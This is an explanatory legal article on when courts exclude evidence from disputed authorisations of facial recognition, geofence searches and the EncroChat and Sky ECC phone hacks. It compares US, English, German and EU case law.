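# What courts do with evidence from AI and algorithmic tools whose authorisation is disputed

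## Why reliable evidence can still be thrown out

Police forces use software to compare faces, identify phones near a crime scene and sort millions of intercepted messages. Each of these uses needs a legal basis, such as a statute, a judge's warrant or an order that a prosecutor has the power to make. Sometimes a court later finds that the basis was faulty. Nobody may have had the power to permit the search, the wrong authority may have permitted it, or officers may have gone beyond its limits or misled the judge who signed the warrant. The term authorisation defect covers all of these. The court must then decide whether the prosecution may still use what the police found. Refusing to allow it is called exclusion, which American lawyers also call suppression, and it can remove evidence that nobody doubts is true.

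*State v. Tolbert* (2025), an Ohio Court of Appeals decision in a Cleveland murder case, illustrates most of the difficulty. On 14 February 2024 a man shot Blake Story twice in the back on a city street. Cameras recorded the shooting, but detectives could not identify the gunman. Six days later, on a live street camera, they saw a man with the same build, hair, clothing and walk go to a nearby shop. They took still images from the shop's video and sent them to a fusion center, an office that pools intelligence for several police agencies. The center used Clearview AI, facial recognition software that compares a face image with a database and returns a ranked list of possible matches. The search pointed to Qeyeon Tolbert, and detectives learned that he was on parole at an apartment on the street they had been watching. A judge signed a search warrant the same day. In the apartment officers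 found a 9 mm pistol and a black Adidas tracksuit.

A defence lawyer can challenge each step of that chain as unreliable or unlawful. The shop's video may be too blurred to show a face clearly, or the police may have taken it without authority. The software may pick out a stranger who looks like the gunman, or the police may have had no power to run the search. The warrant application may point to the wrong apartment, or the detective may have kept something from the judge. An unlawful search would not make the pistol any less reliable as evidence, because a laboratory could still compare it with the bullets. Yet in January 2025 the trial judge excluded it, along with everything else from the apartment. The Court of Appeals reversed that ruling in September because the judge had not made the findings the law requires, and by April 2026 the State was appealing a second time.

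Disputes about authorisation are about lawfulness, but reliability matters when courts consider probable cause, the level of justified suspicion American police need to get a warrant or make an arrest. A weak tool may not supply it. The ACLU's *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed on Tolbert's side with three other groups, describes how a face search works. The software turns the unknown face into a numerical template, scores its similarity to each template in the database, and lists candidates in order of score. A high score means that two images are similar by the algorithm's measure, which is not enough to identify someone. The ACLU counts at least 14 known wrongful arrests that followed from mistaken results.

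A federal court in Kentucky is now hearing a suit over one such arrest. Alain Vizcay Osorio, who is suing the detective, spent time in jail on suspicion of cheque fraud after a face match. Prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed that he had not been at the bank. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), Judge S. Chad Meredith let the suit go ahead in November 2026 and ruled that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on an uncorroborated AI conclusion. When an arrest has no other basis, unreliability is itself a legal defect. Otherwise, reliability and legality are separate questions, and a perfectly accurate search may still be illegal.

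### Where an authorisation defect can lie

The fault can arise at four places.

- In collecting the data on which the tool works. Clearview compares faces with photographs scraped from the internet, so if a privacy law forbade the scraping, the fault was there before any officer ran a search.
- In the permission to run the tool. In *Chatrie*, a robbery case from Virginia, police used a geofence warrant, which orders a company to find every device that was in a given area at a given time; the trial judge found it too broad because, as EFF, an American digital-rights group, recounts, it took in over 70,000 square metres of a busy district without grounds to suspect each person there.
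- In what the police tell the authorising judge. The detective in *Tolbert* wrote that police had "received an identification" through the fusion center and left out the facial recognition.
- In the choice of the body that gives permission. German prosecutors, acting without a judge, asked France for messages from the encrypted phone service EncroChat, and the Regional Court of Berlin thought that only a court could make such a request.

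Police hacked EncroChat, and later a similar service named Sky ECC, without using AI to break into either. They belong with the AI cases because they are the main European test of disputed authorisation and because software processed the captured data in bulk. From EncroChat alone, investigators analysed over 120 million messages and calls by more than 60,000 users, too many for any officer to go through unaided. The legal argument over who may permit such a capture applies equally to any software that sorts the results.

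Where the fault lies matters because it determines who is to blame. If a detective misleads a judge, a court can hold that against the police. But an officer who carries out a warrant that the judge drew too widely appears to have followed instructions.

### Proof and leads

Prosecutors may offer an AI system's output as evidence, for example by calling an expert to testify that software matched the defendant's face to a video. Police may also use the output as an investigative lead, which guides their inquiries and never goes before the jury. The results in *Tolbert* came with a disclaimer that investigators were to treat them as leads and verify any identification independently, and that nobody was to use them as evidence in court or in any court filing. The police department in Osorio's case has a similar policy, according to his complaint.

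Most disputes concern investigative leads, for practical reasons. A ranked list of lookalikes is poor proof, and the vendor or agency has usually warned against using it as proof. By trial, the prosecution also tends to have better evidence. If a search of the suspect's home turned up a pistol, for example, the prosecution doesn't need to tell the jury why officers searched there.

Tolbert asked for a Daubert hearing, in which an American judge tests whether scientific evidence is sound enough for a jury. The trial court did not hold one because the State did not intend to introduce the face match at trial. Since it was only a lead, the software that led police to him was not put through the ordinary reliability test. He could still challenge the warrant, so his complaint about facial recognition became an argument about what a detective had told a judge. Defendants can make that challenge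 only if they know about the search, and the ACLU cites a *Washington Post* investigation which found that police routinely kept it from them. In the EncroChat cases, by contrast, the captured messages are themselves the proof.

### Exclusion and derived evidence

The Ohio prosecutors never meant to use the face match, so excluding it alone would not have hurt their case. They want to keep the pistol, which is derived evidence, meaning evidence that police found only because of an earlier search or match. American lawyers call such evidence "fruit of the poisonous tree", and if the earlier search was unlawful, a court may exclude what it led to as well.

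US courts have cut this doctrine back. Derived evidence stays in if the police would inevitably have found it anyway, if they had a lawful and independent source for it, or if its link to the original wrong is too remote. Defendants can also seek exclusion only for violations of their own rights, so they cannot exclude evidence because of an illegal search of somebody else's phone. In *Tolbert*, the office of Ohio Attorney General Dave Yost relies on the independent source exception. It argues that ordinary detective work supported the warrant regardless of the facial recognition match, according to Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition*. The strength of that argument depends on how much of the warrant application is left without the name the match produced. The Record, a news site, reports from the court papers that police did not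 identify Tolbert without the software.

German courts are much more willing to admit derived evidence. Some German statutes bar the authorities from "utilising" an item as evidence (*verwerten*), which still allows the police to follow it up. For instance, a suspect's coerced statement is inadmissible, but officers may investigate the accomplices it names. Other provisions bar any "use" (*verwenden*), including as a starting point for further inquiries. The weaker wording almost never covers a lead, since a lead is by definition not utilised as proof.

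### The American, English and German approaches

In the United States, courts exclude unlawfully obtained evidence mainly to deter police misconduct. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, but a breach does not by itself lead to exclusion, according to the official summary of *Herring v. United States* (2009) on FindLaw. Officers in Alabama arrested Bennie Dean Herring on a warrant that a neighbouring county had withdrawn months earlier without correcting its computer records, and they found drugs and a gun on him. The Supreme Court allowed the evidence. For exclusion, it required police conduct "sufficiently deliberate that exclusion can meaningfully deter it" (quoted in Indiana Courts, 2009) and culpable enough to justify the harm that exclusion does to the justice system. Deliberate, reckless or grossly negligent conduct can meet that standard, as can recurring negligence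 in some circumstances, but an isolated clerical error does not. The same reasoning supports the good-faith exception, which allows evidence if officers reasonably relied on a warrant that a court later finds invalid.

Under section 78 of the *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984*, an English judge may refuse prosecution evidence if, in all the circumstances, including how the police obtained it, admitting it would damage "the fairness of the proceedings" so badly that the judge should keep it out. No rule requires exclusion merely because the police obtained the evidence illegally, according to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 4 Key facts checklists*, a guide for law students. The question is whether the earlier conduct threatens the fairness of the trial, and a judge may think a direction to the jury is enough. Doughty Street Chambers' *The exclusion of unlawfully obtained evidence* contrasts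 this balancing with the approach of American judges, who it says exclude such evidence "almost automatically". That contrast was once fair, but since *Herring* it considerably overstates the American position.

German courts weigh the breach against the interest in finding out what happened. The legal scholar Ernst Beling proposed a balancing test in 1903, and the high courts still apply a version of it. Because trial courts have their own duty to establish the facts, exclusion must remain an exception. Judges consider how grave the violation was, whether officials committed it knowingly, what the broken rule was meant to protect, how serious the alleged crime is and how much the evidence matters. They exclude some evidence without any weighing, above all statements obtained by force or threats. *Prade v. Germany*, a European Court of Human Rights case reproduced in the database Lexploria,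 illustrates the test. Police searching a shared flat under an unlawful warrant came across hashish. A district court considered the intrusion too severe to admit the drugs. The court of appeal quashed that judgment in 2006 and instead balanced the defendant's right to respect for his home against the public interest in prosecution. EU law now limits this balancing because it prevails over conflicting national rules (the principle of primacy).

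Suppose the Cleveland pistol came before all three courts. An American judge would ask whether the detective deliberately or recklessly misled the judge who issued the warrant. An English judge would probably admit the pistol, because the defence could examine it and contest whose it was, so a fair trial would still be possible. In a German court, the murder charge would weigh heavily for admission, and a finding that the detective deliberately deceived the judge would weigh heavily against it.

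### The argument over excluding true evidence

The main argument for excluding reliable evidence is that it deters illegal searches. In *Elkins v. United States* (1960), the Supreme Court said the exclusionary rule is meant "to prevent, not to repair". It compels respect for the Fourth Amendment because police have less reason to search illegally if they can't use what they find. Judges have given other reasons too. A court that convicts on the proceeds of official lawbreaking takes part in it, and a right may mean little if officials can violate it without consequence. These reasons lead to different results when an officer makes an honest mistake. There is nobody to deter, but the person whose home the police searched has suffered the same intrusion.

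One objection to excluding reliable evidence is that it keeps the truth from the jury. Yost's office raised this objection by asking whether the State may tell the jury that police found in Tolbert's apartment the gun used to shoot Story. The Record reports that prosecutors in the case say they cannot obtain a murder conviction without the excluded evidence. Exclusion also benefits only defendants against whom the police found something, and the benefit may be far out of proportion to the wrong, as when a small error in a warrant frees a killer.

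Both sides tend to understate how hard it is to tell whether exclusion deters. Exclusion can deter only if officers learn what became of their evidence and care about it. In *Tolbert*, eleven months passed between the search and the first ruling. Germany has no statistics on how its exclusion rules operate, and scholars there doubt that the rules do much to educate individual officers, whose work is far removed from any trial.

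Exclusion does not help Osorio, because there was no evidence to exclude. His remedy is to sue the detective for damages. Critics of exclusion would rather rely on such remedies, which punish the officer without losing the evidence, but a person can sue over a face match only after learning of it.

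## EncroChat in the German courts and the EU Court of Justice

A court that excludes EncroChat messages may have to acquit, because prosecutors often have no other evidence. German judges have argued since 2021 over who had the power to authorise capturing the messages and transferring them to Germany.

### How police took the messages

EncroChat phones were Android devices with modified hardware and software. Dealers charged between €1,000 and €2,000 for a typical six-month contract, according to the technology magazine Computer Weekly. French police found the phones on drug traffickers in 2016 and 2017 and traced the company's servers to a data centre in Roubaix, in northern France.

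The clearest official account of the hack is in *Arrêt de la Cour (grande chambre)* (2024), the judgment of the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, in case C-670/22. The case concerned a Berlin defendant named only as M.N. With a judge's permission, French police copied data from the EncroChat server in 2018 and 2019. A joint investigation team that included Dutch experts used the data to develop a Trojan, a program that poses as something harmless. In spring 2020, with the authorisation of a criminal court in Lille, police installed it on the server and sent it to the phones disguised as an update. Of the 66,134 registered users, it affected 32,477 in 122 countries, including about 4,600 in Germany.

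Accounts of the Dutch role differ. Computer Weekly reports that the Dutch Supreme Court said in a ruling that the Netherlands had helped develop the tool for Sky ECC but not the one for EncroChat. According to *EncroChat*, Lannier's (2026) chronology of the litigation, France's Court of Cassation examined the file and held that police had captured the messages in readable form, so nobody had decrypted them. It is therefore misleading to say that police cracked the encryption.

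The capture ran from 1 April 2020 until late June, when EncroChat's administrators discovered it and shut the network down. Lannier cites official figures showing that by 2023 the capture had led to 6,558 arrests and the seizure or freezing of nearly €900 million. Merkevičius (2025) reports in *The Significance of the Court of Justice of the European Union Judgment* that investigators opened more than 2,000 preliminary investigations in Germany alone.

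### How the data reached Germany

German officials knew about the operation before it began. On 9 March 2020 they joined a video conference at Eurojust, the EU agency through which national prosecutors cooperate. French and Dutch officials described the plan to capture data, including from phones outside France, and the Germans said they were interested in data on German users. Four days later the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) opened an investigation into unknown EncroChat users, reasoning that using the service was itself grounds to suspect serious crime. The public prosecutor general's office in Frankfurt opened its own case against unknown persons on 20 March.

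On 27 March the joint team sent a message through the secure system of Europol, the EU's police agency. The team asked interested states to confirm that they knew how it would take data from phones on their territory, and to promise not to use the data in current investigations without permission. The BKA confirmed, and from 3 April to 28 June it consulted the German users' data that arrived daily on a Europol server.

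The Frankfurt prosecutors did not send France a European Investigation Order (EIO) until 2 June. An EIO is a request from one EU state to another to gather or hand over evidence under Directive 2014/41/EU. The prosecutors asked for permission to use the data in criminal proceedings without restriction. The Lille court agreed on 13 June, according to the timeline in Computer Weekly's *German court finds hacked EncroChat phone evidence inadmissible*. The Frankfurt prosecutors sent two more EIOs for additional data and passed the cases of individual suspects, including M.N., to local prosecutors.

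### What software did with the messages afterwards

The BKA looked at data from phones used in Germany, so somebody had already sorted the material by country. The court record contains little else about this stage. The Luxembourg judgment describes the Trojan, the Europol server and the daily downloads, but not the programs that searched or ranked the messages, and it does not mention machine learning. A defendant therefore cannot learn from it whether a program picked out his chats or passed over others that might have helped him. Partouche and Berthélémy, a Paris lawyer and a policy adviser at the digital-rights network EDRi, write that outsiders do not know how French authorities or Europol stored, allocated and filtered the data.

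Partouche and Berthélémy report that the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, considers spyware such as Pegasus a threat to the very essence of the right to privacy. They find many similarities between Pegasus and the Trojan that captured the EncroChat messages. This objection is to the hacking, so it would apply even if officers had read every message by hand. Partouche and Berthélémy also worry about how the data is processed later. A 2022 reform lets Europol process large datasets as an exception to its own data protection rules and keep investigative data for long periods, so police can return to old captures without concrete suspicion against anyone.

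### The German ruling of 2022 and the Berlin court's questions

The Berlin Regional Court first refused to use EncroChat messages as evidence on 1 July 2021. A higher Berlin court reversed that decision within two months. In March 2022 the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, or BGH), Germany's highest criminal court, ruled in a Hamburg drug case that the messages could be used.

The BGH later summarised its reasoning in *5 StR 528/24* (2025). It held that German law governed whether a German court could use what France had sent, and that the French operation had not violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. France might have breached a duty to notify Germany, but under the usual balancing test that breach did not justify excluding the evidence. Article 6(1)(b) of the directive allows an authority to issue an EIO only if it could have ordered the same measure under the same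 conditions in a similar domestic case, but the BGH thought this condition did not apply to evidence that France already held. To compensate, it restricted the trial court's use of the messages by applying the strictest limit it could find in German criminal procedure. That limit governs the results of an "online search", a covert search of a whole device, and allows their reuse only for a list of especially serious crimes, which included dealing in large quantities of drugs.

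The Berlin Regional Court disagreed, and in October 2022 it referred the dispute to the EU Court of Justice. It thought that only a court could have issued the EIOs, and only on concrete suspicion against each user. It also thought that German prosecutors could not ask for the data unless a German court could have ordered a similar hack. Because the French authorities had classified their technique as a defence secret, no expert could check the data.

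German courts that admitted the messages had applied a balancing test, relying on the gravity of the crimes that the messages revealed. The Berlin judges asked whether a court may rely on those crimes when the capture was unlawful precisely because nobody had evidence of them beforehand. The Court of Justice never answered that question directly.

An Advocate General proposes a solution before the judges decide. In *Opinion of Advocate General Ćapeta*, delivered in October 2023, Ćapeta (2023) treated the French interception as independent of the German EIOs and left admissibility to national law. The judges largely followed her on 30 April 2024.

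### What the Court of Justice decided

In deciding whether a prosecutor could issue the EIO, the Court of Justice separated the gathering of evidence from its transfer. The directive lets prosecutors as well as judges issue an EIO, provided that they are competent in the case. If a German prosecutor may order the transfer of evidence that another German authority already holds, the same prosecutor may ask France for evidence it already holds, even if only a judge could have ordered its collection. If German law reserves such transfers to a judge, the prosecutor cannot issue the EIO. The German government argued that section 100e(6) of the Code of Criminal Procedure lets prosecutors order such transfers, and the Court left the Berlin judges to decide whether that was right.

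Because of the same separation, a prosecutor requesting evidence must meet every condition that domestic law sets for a transfer, but not the conditions for gathering the evidence. Concrete suspicion against each user is required only if domestic law makes it a condition of transfer. Secrecy about the French technique does not prevent an EIO either, because the authorities can assess the integrity of the evidence only once they have it, and the later trial must be fair.

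The Court also held that the prosecutor may not review whether France gathered the data properly. EU states must presume that the others respect fundamental rights unless evidence shows otherwise. This applied even though French police had collected the data on German territory and in Germany's interest. The Court accepted that Article 6(1)(b) is meant to stop authorities from evading domestic safeguards. It saw no sign of evasion here, but told the Berlin court to check. If the transfer turned out to be disproportionate or in breach of domestic rules, German law would determine the consequences.

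The prosecution did less well on notification. Article 31 of the directive applies when one state intercepts the communications of a person in another state without needing that state's technical help. The BGH had doubted whether hacking a phone counts as interception. The Court of Justice held that it does, so France had to notify Germany before the interception if it already knew that targets were in Germany, and otherwise as soon as it found out. Each state chooses the authority that receives these notices. If France could not tell which authority Germany had chosen, it could notify any German authority that seemed suitable, which then had to forward the notice to the right one.

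The notified state then has 96 hours to object. If its own law would not allow the interception in a similar domestic case, its authority may tell the intercepting state to stop, or not to start. It may also forbid the use of data already captured or set conditions on its use. The Court read "may" as leaving the authority a choice. The German statute that implements Article 31 instead requires the authority to object or set conditions whenever German law would not allow the measure.

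The BGH had treated Article 31 as a protection for Germany's sovereignty. According to the Court of Justice, it also protects the people whose communications are intercepted, including from having the data used to prosecute them in the notified state. A defendant can therefore complain that the intercepting state gave no notice. But the Court did not specify a consequence for failing to give notice, so the defendant still has to persuade a national court to exclude the evidence.

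### Why EU law leaves most exclusion rules to each state

The Berlin court also asked whether EU law requires judges to exclude evidence that the authorities obtained in breach of it. The Court of Justice replied that, as EU law stands, this is in principle a matter for national law alone. Where the EU has no rules of its own, each state sets the procedures by which people enforce their EU rights. This principle, called national procedural autonomy, has two limits.

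Under the principle of equivalence, a state may not treat claims based on EU law less favourably than similar domestic claims. The Berlin judges saw this as an argument for excluding the EncroChat evidence. They said German courts would refuse to use evidence from a phone tap that no judge had ordered and no concrete suspicion supported. If they are right, a German court could not be more lenient just because the prosecutors broke an EU rule instead of a German one.

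Under the principle of effectiveness, national rules may not make it impossible in practice, or excessively difficult, to exercise an EU right. A rule that barred defendants from ever complaining about a missing notification would clearly be open to challenge on this ground, but it is much harder to challenge a rule under which courts hear the complaint, weigh it and usually reject it.

The primacy of EU law requires national courts to set aside national law only where it conflicts with an EU rule. On most of the questions in M.N.'s case, the directive refers back to national law, so a German court complies with EU law by applying German law. EU law therefore sets a minimum standard. A state may exclude more evidence than EU law requires, but it may not admit evidence that its courts must disregard under EU law.

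### When a court must disregard the evidence

Article 14(7) of the directive sets the minimum standard by requiring states to respect the rights of the defence and the fairness of the proceedings when they assess evidence from a European Investigation Order. The Court of Justice held that this obliges a criminal court to disregard such evidence if the accused cannot comment on it effectively and it is likely to have a preponderant influence on the findings of fact.

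The Court took this test from its cases on data retention laws, which make telecoms companies keep records of their customers' communications. It cited *Prokuratuur* (2021), an Estonian case about access to such records, and *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) for the general rule of national autonomy. According to the Berlin court, *Prokuratuur* allows states to protect a suspect from unlawfully obtained evidence by having judges exclude it, give it less weight or take the illegality into account in sentencing. But judges must exclude decisive evidence if the accused cannot comment on it effectively, because the trial would otherwise be unfair.

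The Hamburg case shows how the test works. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *2 BvR 684/22* (2024), the accused admitted using an EncroChat phone and wholly or partly confessed to most of the ten drug deals on which the court convicted him. He contested two, an offer to sell five kilograms of cocaine and an agreement to buy three kilograms of marijuana.

A court could start with the condition that the chats had a preponderant influence. They probably did not meet it for the deals the defendant admitted, because they mostly supported his confession and filled in details he had forgotten. They did meet it for the two contested deals, where the trial court relied mainly on them to reject his account.

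Whether the defendant could comment effectively on the messages depends on what he needed to be able to challenge. He could read them, and he disputed them, saying that somebody else had been using the phone at the time of the cocaine offer and that he had only pretended to want the marijuana. If it is enough to dispute what the messages mean and who wrote them, he had that opportunity. But his lawyer also objected that details of the French software were a military secret. If effective comment includes testing whether the messages are complete, correctly dated and attributed to the right sender, he would have needed access to the raw data or to the method.

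If both conditions are met, the judge must disregard the messages however serious the crime, and the German balancing test does not apply. Otherwise, German law rather than the special EU rule determines whether the judge can use them.

According to the journal eucrim, the Court left open what an "effective comment" means in practice and which data the defence must be able to examine. This matters because Partouche and Berthélémy cite technical work that found numerous errors in the EncroChat data, including in message senders and time stamps. French law offers little help. In 2022 the Constitutional Council upheld the use of secret techniques partly because the head of the technical body must certify that decrypted results are "sincere". The Court of Cassation then held that this requirement did not apply to EncroChat, since the police had decrypted nothing. On Lannier's account, the best-known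 case therefore lacked a safeguard that had helped to justify the secrecy.

### What German courts have done since

The Federal Constitutional Court ruled first, declining on 1 November 2024 to take up the Hamburg man's complaint. The BGH had not referred the case to the EU Court of Justice because it considered admissibility a national matter. The Constitutional Court found that reason insufficient, since the answer under German law could depend on how Article 6(1)(b) is read. But it thought the omission had made no difference. By applying the online-search standard, the BGH had in substance checked whether a comparable domestic transfer would be lawful. It had also considered the possibility that Article 31 protects individuals, and would have admitted the messages even if it did.

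The constitutional judges left the usual German balancing test in place. They held that the constitution requires courts to exclude evidence when officials commit serious, deliberate or arbitrary breaches that disregard basic safeguards in a planned or systematic way, or when the evidence touches the core of private life. They found that neither applied.

The Berlin Regional Court nevertheless excluded EncroChat messages again in December 2024, after a months-long trial. According to Computer Weekly, the judges found that French police had taken the data from handsets in Germany, and that Germany had known of the plan and taken part in it. Mutual trust obliged them to accept that the capture was lawful in France, but they still had to ask whether German law would have allowed it. They concluded that no German court would have approved the hack, because the suspicion against EncroChat users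 in general was too weak and investigators might have found the evidence by less intrusive means. They also found that France had not notified Germany in the proper form, and that prosecutors needed a German court's approval to use the data even if they were allowed to request it.

This reasoning did not persuade the BGH. In January 2025 it decided the appeal of a Berlin dealer whom the trial court had acquitted on six cannabis counts. A law in force since April 2024 had removed large-scale cannabis dealing from the list of crimes for which police may use the results of an online search, and German appeal courts disagreed on whether EncroChat messages could still be used to prove it. The BGH accepted that the EU Court of Justice's reading of Article 6(1)(b) bound it, and changed its case law to require prosecutors to test proportionality when they issue the EIO, not only when the trial court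 uses the evidence. But it upheld the Frankfurt request, because a German prosecutor may ask another German authority for existing evidence even while the suspects are unknown.

The correction that the Berlin court had sought thus worked against defendants. Large-scale cannabis dealing was still on the list in 2020, when Frankfurt issued its first EIO, so the later change in the law did not help the accused. Two weeks later, the BGH added in *5 StR 491/23* (2025) that Germany's statutory limits on reusing data do not apply directly to data gathered by foreign police. Courts need only take account of the values behind those limits when they assess proportionality. The BGH overturned a set of Hamburg acquittals on the same basis in *5 StR 692/24* (2025).

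In *5 StR 413/25* (2025), decided on 17 December, the BGH sent the Berlin acquittals of December 2024 back for a new trial, mainly because the Berlin judges had wrongly discounted confessions. The accused had admitted at a custody hearing that he wrote the messages, and dealers whom other courts had convicted said they had sold him cocaine and marijuana by the kilogram. The BGH told the new trial court to follow its own 2025 rulings on the use of EncroChat data.

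The BGH also addressed the secrecy of the hack. The Berlin judges had said that, even if they could use the messages, they would give them little weight because they could not assess the data's reliability. The BGH replied that the judges had identified no concrete sign of manipulation. One known fault, the swapping of sender and recipient identifiers, affected outgoing calls, whereas the charges rested on text messages. Gaps in the chats did not obviously make the surviving messages less credible. The confessions made it easy to trust the data in this case. Without confessions, the same reasoning would disadvantage the defence, which can hardly find concrete signs of manipulation without access to the method. The BGH treated the secrecy as a question of how much weight to give the evidence and did not apply the Luxembourg test.

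The position has not changed since. On 20 May 2026, the BGH dismissed another Berlin defendant's appeal in *5 StR 615/25* and rejected as inadmissible his complaints about the use of EncroChat data.

### The argument over the Luxembourg judgment

The Court defended its approach by pointing out that the EIO replaced a fragmented system in which evidence moved slowly between states. If every prosecutor had to re-examine how a foreign police force had gathered its evidence, the EIO system would become more complex and less effective. A French court had authorised this capture, and a German defendant can still challenge the EIO and contest the evidence at trial. Prosecutors welcomed the ruling, according to Merkevičius. Sachoulidou (2024), in *The Court of Justice in Staatsanwaltschaft Berlin v. M.N. (EncroChat)*, found no great surprises in the Court's reading of the directive and stressed how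 much the ruling leaves to national legislators and courts.

Germany's Federal Prosecutor General also argued in the Hamburg case that EncroChat had no official headquarters or lawful sales channel, and that its phones could exchange messages only with one another, which suggested that almost all its customers were criminals. The Prosecutor General added that German courts already accept gaps in what they know about evidence, for example when the authorities shield an informant's identity. The comparison with informants is limited, because judges treat an unseen informant's word with particular caution, while EncroChat messages have sometimes been the only evidence.

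Partouche and Berthélémy argue that the Court's main failing was to ignore the risk of forum shopping, in which police have a measure carried out wherever the rules are loosest. They cite the Berlin court's view that the German authorities knew beforehand that the capture would extend to German territory, and that the Frankfurt investigation existed only to receive data. A German judge would have had to approve any German request for France to hack phones in Germany. Prosecutors avoided that step by waiting until France held the data. Partouche and Berthélémy also object that the Court took its test for excluding evidence from the data-retention cases but left out those cases' requirements on proportionality and on who may approve access.

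The timeline gives the charge some support, since German officials signalled their interest three weeks before the capture began, but it does not show that France acted on Germany's behalf. French police had been investigating EncroChat for years, and roughly six in seven of the affected users were outside Germany, so the operation would probably have gone ahead without German interest. It is easier to argue that German officials took advantage of a hack they could not have obtained in Germany.

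An article in eucrim makes a similar objection. The BKA and the Frankfurt prosecutors knew of the capture but did not bring it before the German judge with jurisdiction. The journal calls this a deliberate circumvention of the requirement for a court order, and German law normally excludes evidence obtained that way. In March 2025 the BGH rejected a version of this argument because the defendant had raised it too late. According to HRRS, an online criminal-law reporter, his lawyers had objected at trial that France failed to notify Germany, but complained only on appeal that the BKA had not informed the local court in Stuttgart.

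Merkevičius reads the judgment more favourably to defendants. He argues that a lawful transfer does not guarantee that a court may use the evidence, and that judges should exclude it whenever the accused cannot meaningfully dispute its authenticity, legality or reliability. The Court's test is narrower, because it also requires that the evidence be likely to have a preponderant influence. His reading is also difficult to reconcile with the rule that German prosecutors may not check how France gathered the data. Users who want a judge to examine whether the hack itself was lawful have to go to a French court.

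## Sky ECC and the question of which court may review a foreign hack

French courts have so far refused to review the hacks for people being prosecuted in other countries, because those people are not parties to any French case. Courts abroad will not review what French police did either. The dispute over which court must hear the complaint is furthest advanced for Sky ECC, the phone network many criminals moved to after EncroChat. An Italian judge excluded the Sky ECC messages in a large mafia trial in October 2026, and a case on the same question is pending before the EU Court of Justice.

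### How police read the Sky ECC traffic

Sky ECC was the world's largest network of encrypted phones, according to Computer Weekly's *French court ruling may lead to legal challenges over state Sky ECC*. Its servers, like EncroChat's, stood in Roubaix. Police intercepted encrypted traffic as it passed through the servers and then had to decrypt it, whereas with EncroChat they had planted a Trojan on the phones. The interception began in June 2019, according to the Dutch crime news site Crimesite's *Advocaat-generaal EU-hof* (2026). Dutch specialists later developed the decryption technique, and from February 2021 police could read messages live. The operation ended in March. By then, a joint French, Belgian and Dutch investigation team working under the name Argus had acquired hundreds of millions of messages, according to Rampioni (2023).

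France's Court of Cassation required no certificate of "sincerity" for EncroChat because police had decrypted nothing. That reason does not apply to Sky ECC, so a French judge reviewing that operation might have to ask for the certificate.

France said it aimed to prosecute the people who ran Sky ECC, including its founder and a distributor, but police collected messages from phones worldwide and passed them to other countries. Defence lawyers argue that the authorisation was defective because police had no concrete suspicion against the individual users of some 170,000 devices, an approach that the German lawyer Christian Lödden compared to "fishing with dynamite". They also say that France never gave the states where the phones were the notice that Article 31 of the EIO directive requires.

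The complaint about notification has the stronger legal basis. In June 2025 the French Court of Cassation ruled that France must notify other EU states when it intercepts data from devices on their territory, and that failing to do so could make the evidence unlawful. Justus Reisinger, a Dutch lawyer who worked on the Luxembourg case, told Computer Weekly that if a court admitted the complaint, it would almost certainly declare the Sky ECC evidence unlawful. His forecast looks too confident, since the Court of Justice set no fixed consequence for failing to notify in its EncroChat judgment.

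### Why no judge has heard the complaint

The case now in Luxembourg concerns a man whom Germany prosecuted for drug trafficking. Germany asked France for Sky ECC data in July 2020 and received it in August 2022, according to Computer Weekly. He went into pre-trial detention that October, and his trial opened a year later. The German court had to presume that the French operation was lawful. In February 2024 his lawyers asked the Paris Court of Appeal to annul the interception. The court ruled on 18 June that he had no right to have a French court examine the evidence against him, and he appealed to the Court of Cassation.

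Defendants in France are better placed to challenge the evidence. Lannier's chronology, *EncroChat*, describes a 2022 case in Nancy that grew out of the Lille investigation. The accused complained that key documents from Lille were missing from his file, so he could not test whether the evidence was lawful. The Court of Cassation rejected the complaint because he could ask the investigating judge in Lille for the original file and appeal against a refusal. Under the same ruling, a defendant who denies having used EncroChat may still contest the capture if investigators attribute a phone to him, since he would otherwise have to incriminate himself to complain.

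The man in Nancy was not a party to the Lille investigation either, but being a defendant in a French case was enough. A user prosecuted in Germany on the basis of messages from the same capture lacks that status, even if his situation is otherwise similar.

### The European Court of Human Rights and the remedy in France

Two EncroChat users facing prosecution in the United Kingdom took the problem to the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints under the European Convention on Human Rights. British prosecutors had obtained their data from France through an EIO. In *A.L. and E.J. v. France*, decided on 24 September 2024, the Court accepted that France had jurisdiction over the capture and transfer of the data, even though the users were in the United Kingdom, but it declared their applications inadmissible. According to the Court's *Inadmissibility decision concerning France*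 (2024), the applicants had an effective remedy in France against both the capture and the transfer. ACA-Europe (2024), an association of supreme administrative courts, classifies the ground for inadmissibility as failure to exhaust domestic remedies under Article 35(1) of the Convention.

Strasbourg therefore did not decide whether the hack was lawful. Its reason, that the French remedy had not been used, is hard to reconcile with what French courts have done. Three months earlier the Paris Court of Appeal had turned away the man from Germany. A year later the Court of Cassation found that French law gives people accused abroad no way to contest evidence that France has shared under an EIO. The Court of Cassation is the better authority on French procedure. If its reading is right, Strasbourg could hardly reject a new applicant for failing to use the French remedy. But governments that want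 to send defendants to France can still cite Strasbourg's 2024 decision as a precedent.

### The Italian Court of Cassation's earlier line

Italian prosecutors also obtained Sky ECC chats from France. In 2024 the Joint Chambers of Italy's Court of Cassation, which settle disputed points of law, held that prosecutors may acquire such chats through a European Investigation Order and use them in Italian trials (Scarlato 2024, *Commento alle sentenze delle Sezioni Unite relative al caso dei c.d. ”criptofonini*). The judges treated the chats as records from another criminal case, which an Italian prosecutor may request without a judge's authorisation.

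As a safeguard, the Joint Chambers also required the court of the state that issued the EIO to verify respect for fundamental rights, including the right of defence and the guarantee of a fair trial, according to the commentary *Sky ECC*, which reproduces the court's provisional notice of its answers. This leaves open how an Italian judge can verify anything about an operation that took place in France. In an earlier judgment in a murder case, the Corte di cassazione (2023) cited a presumption that foreign judicial authorities have acted lawfully, which is difficult to rebut without the foreign file.

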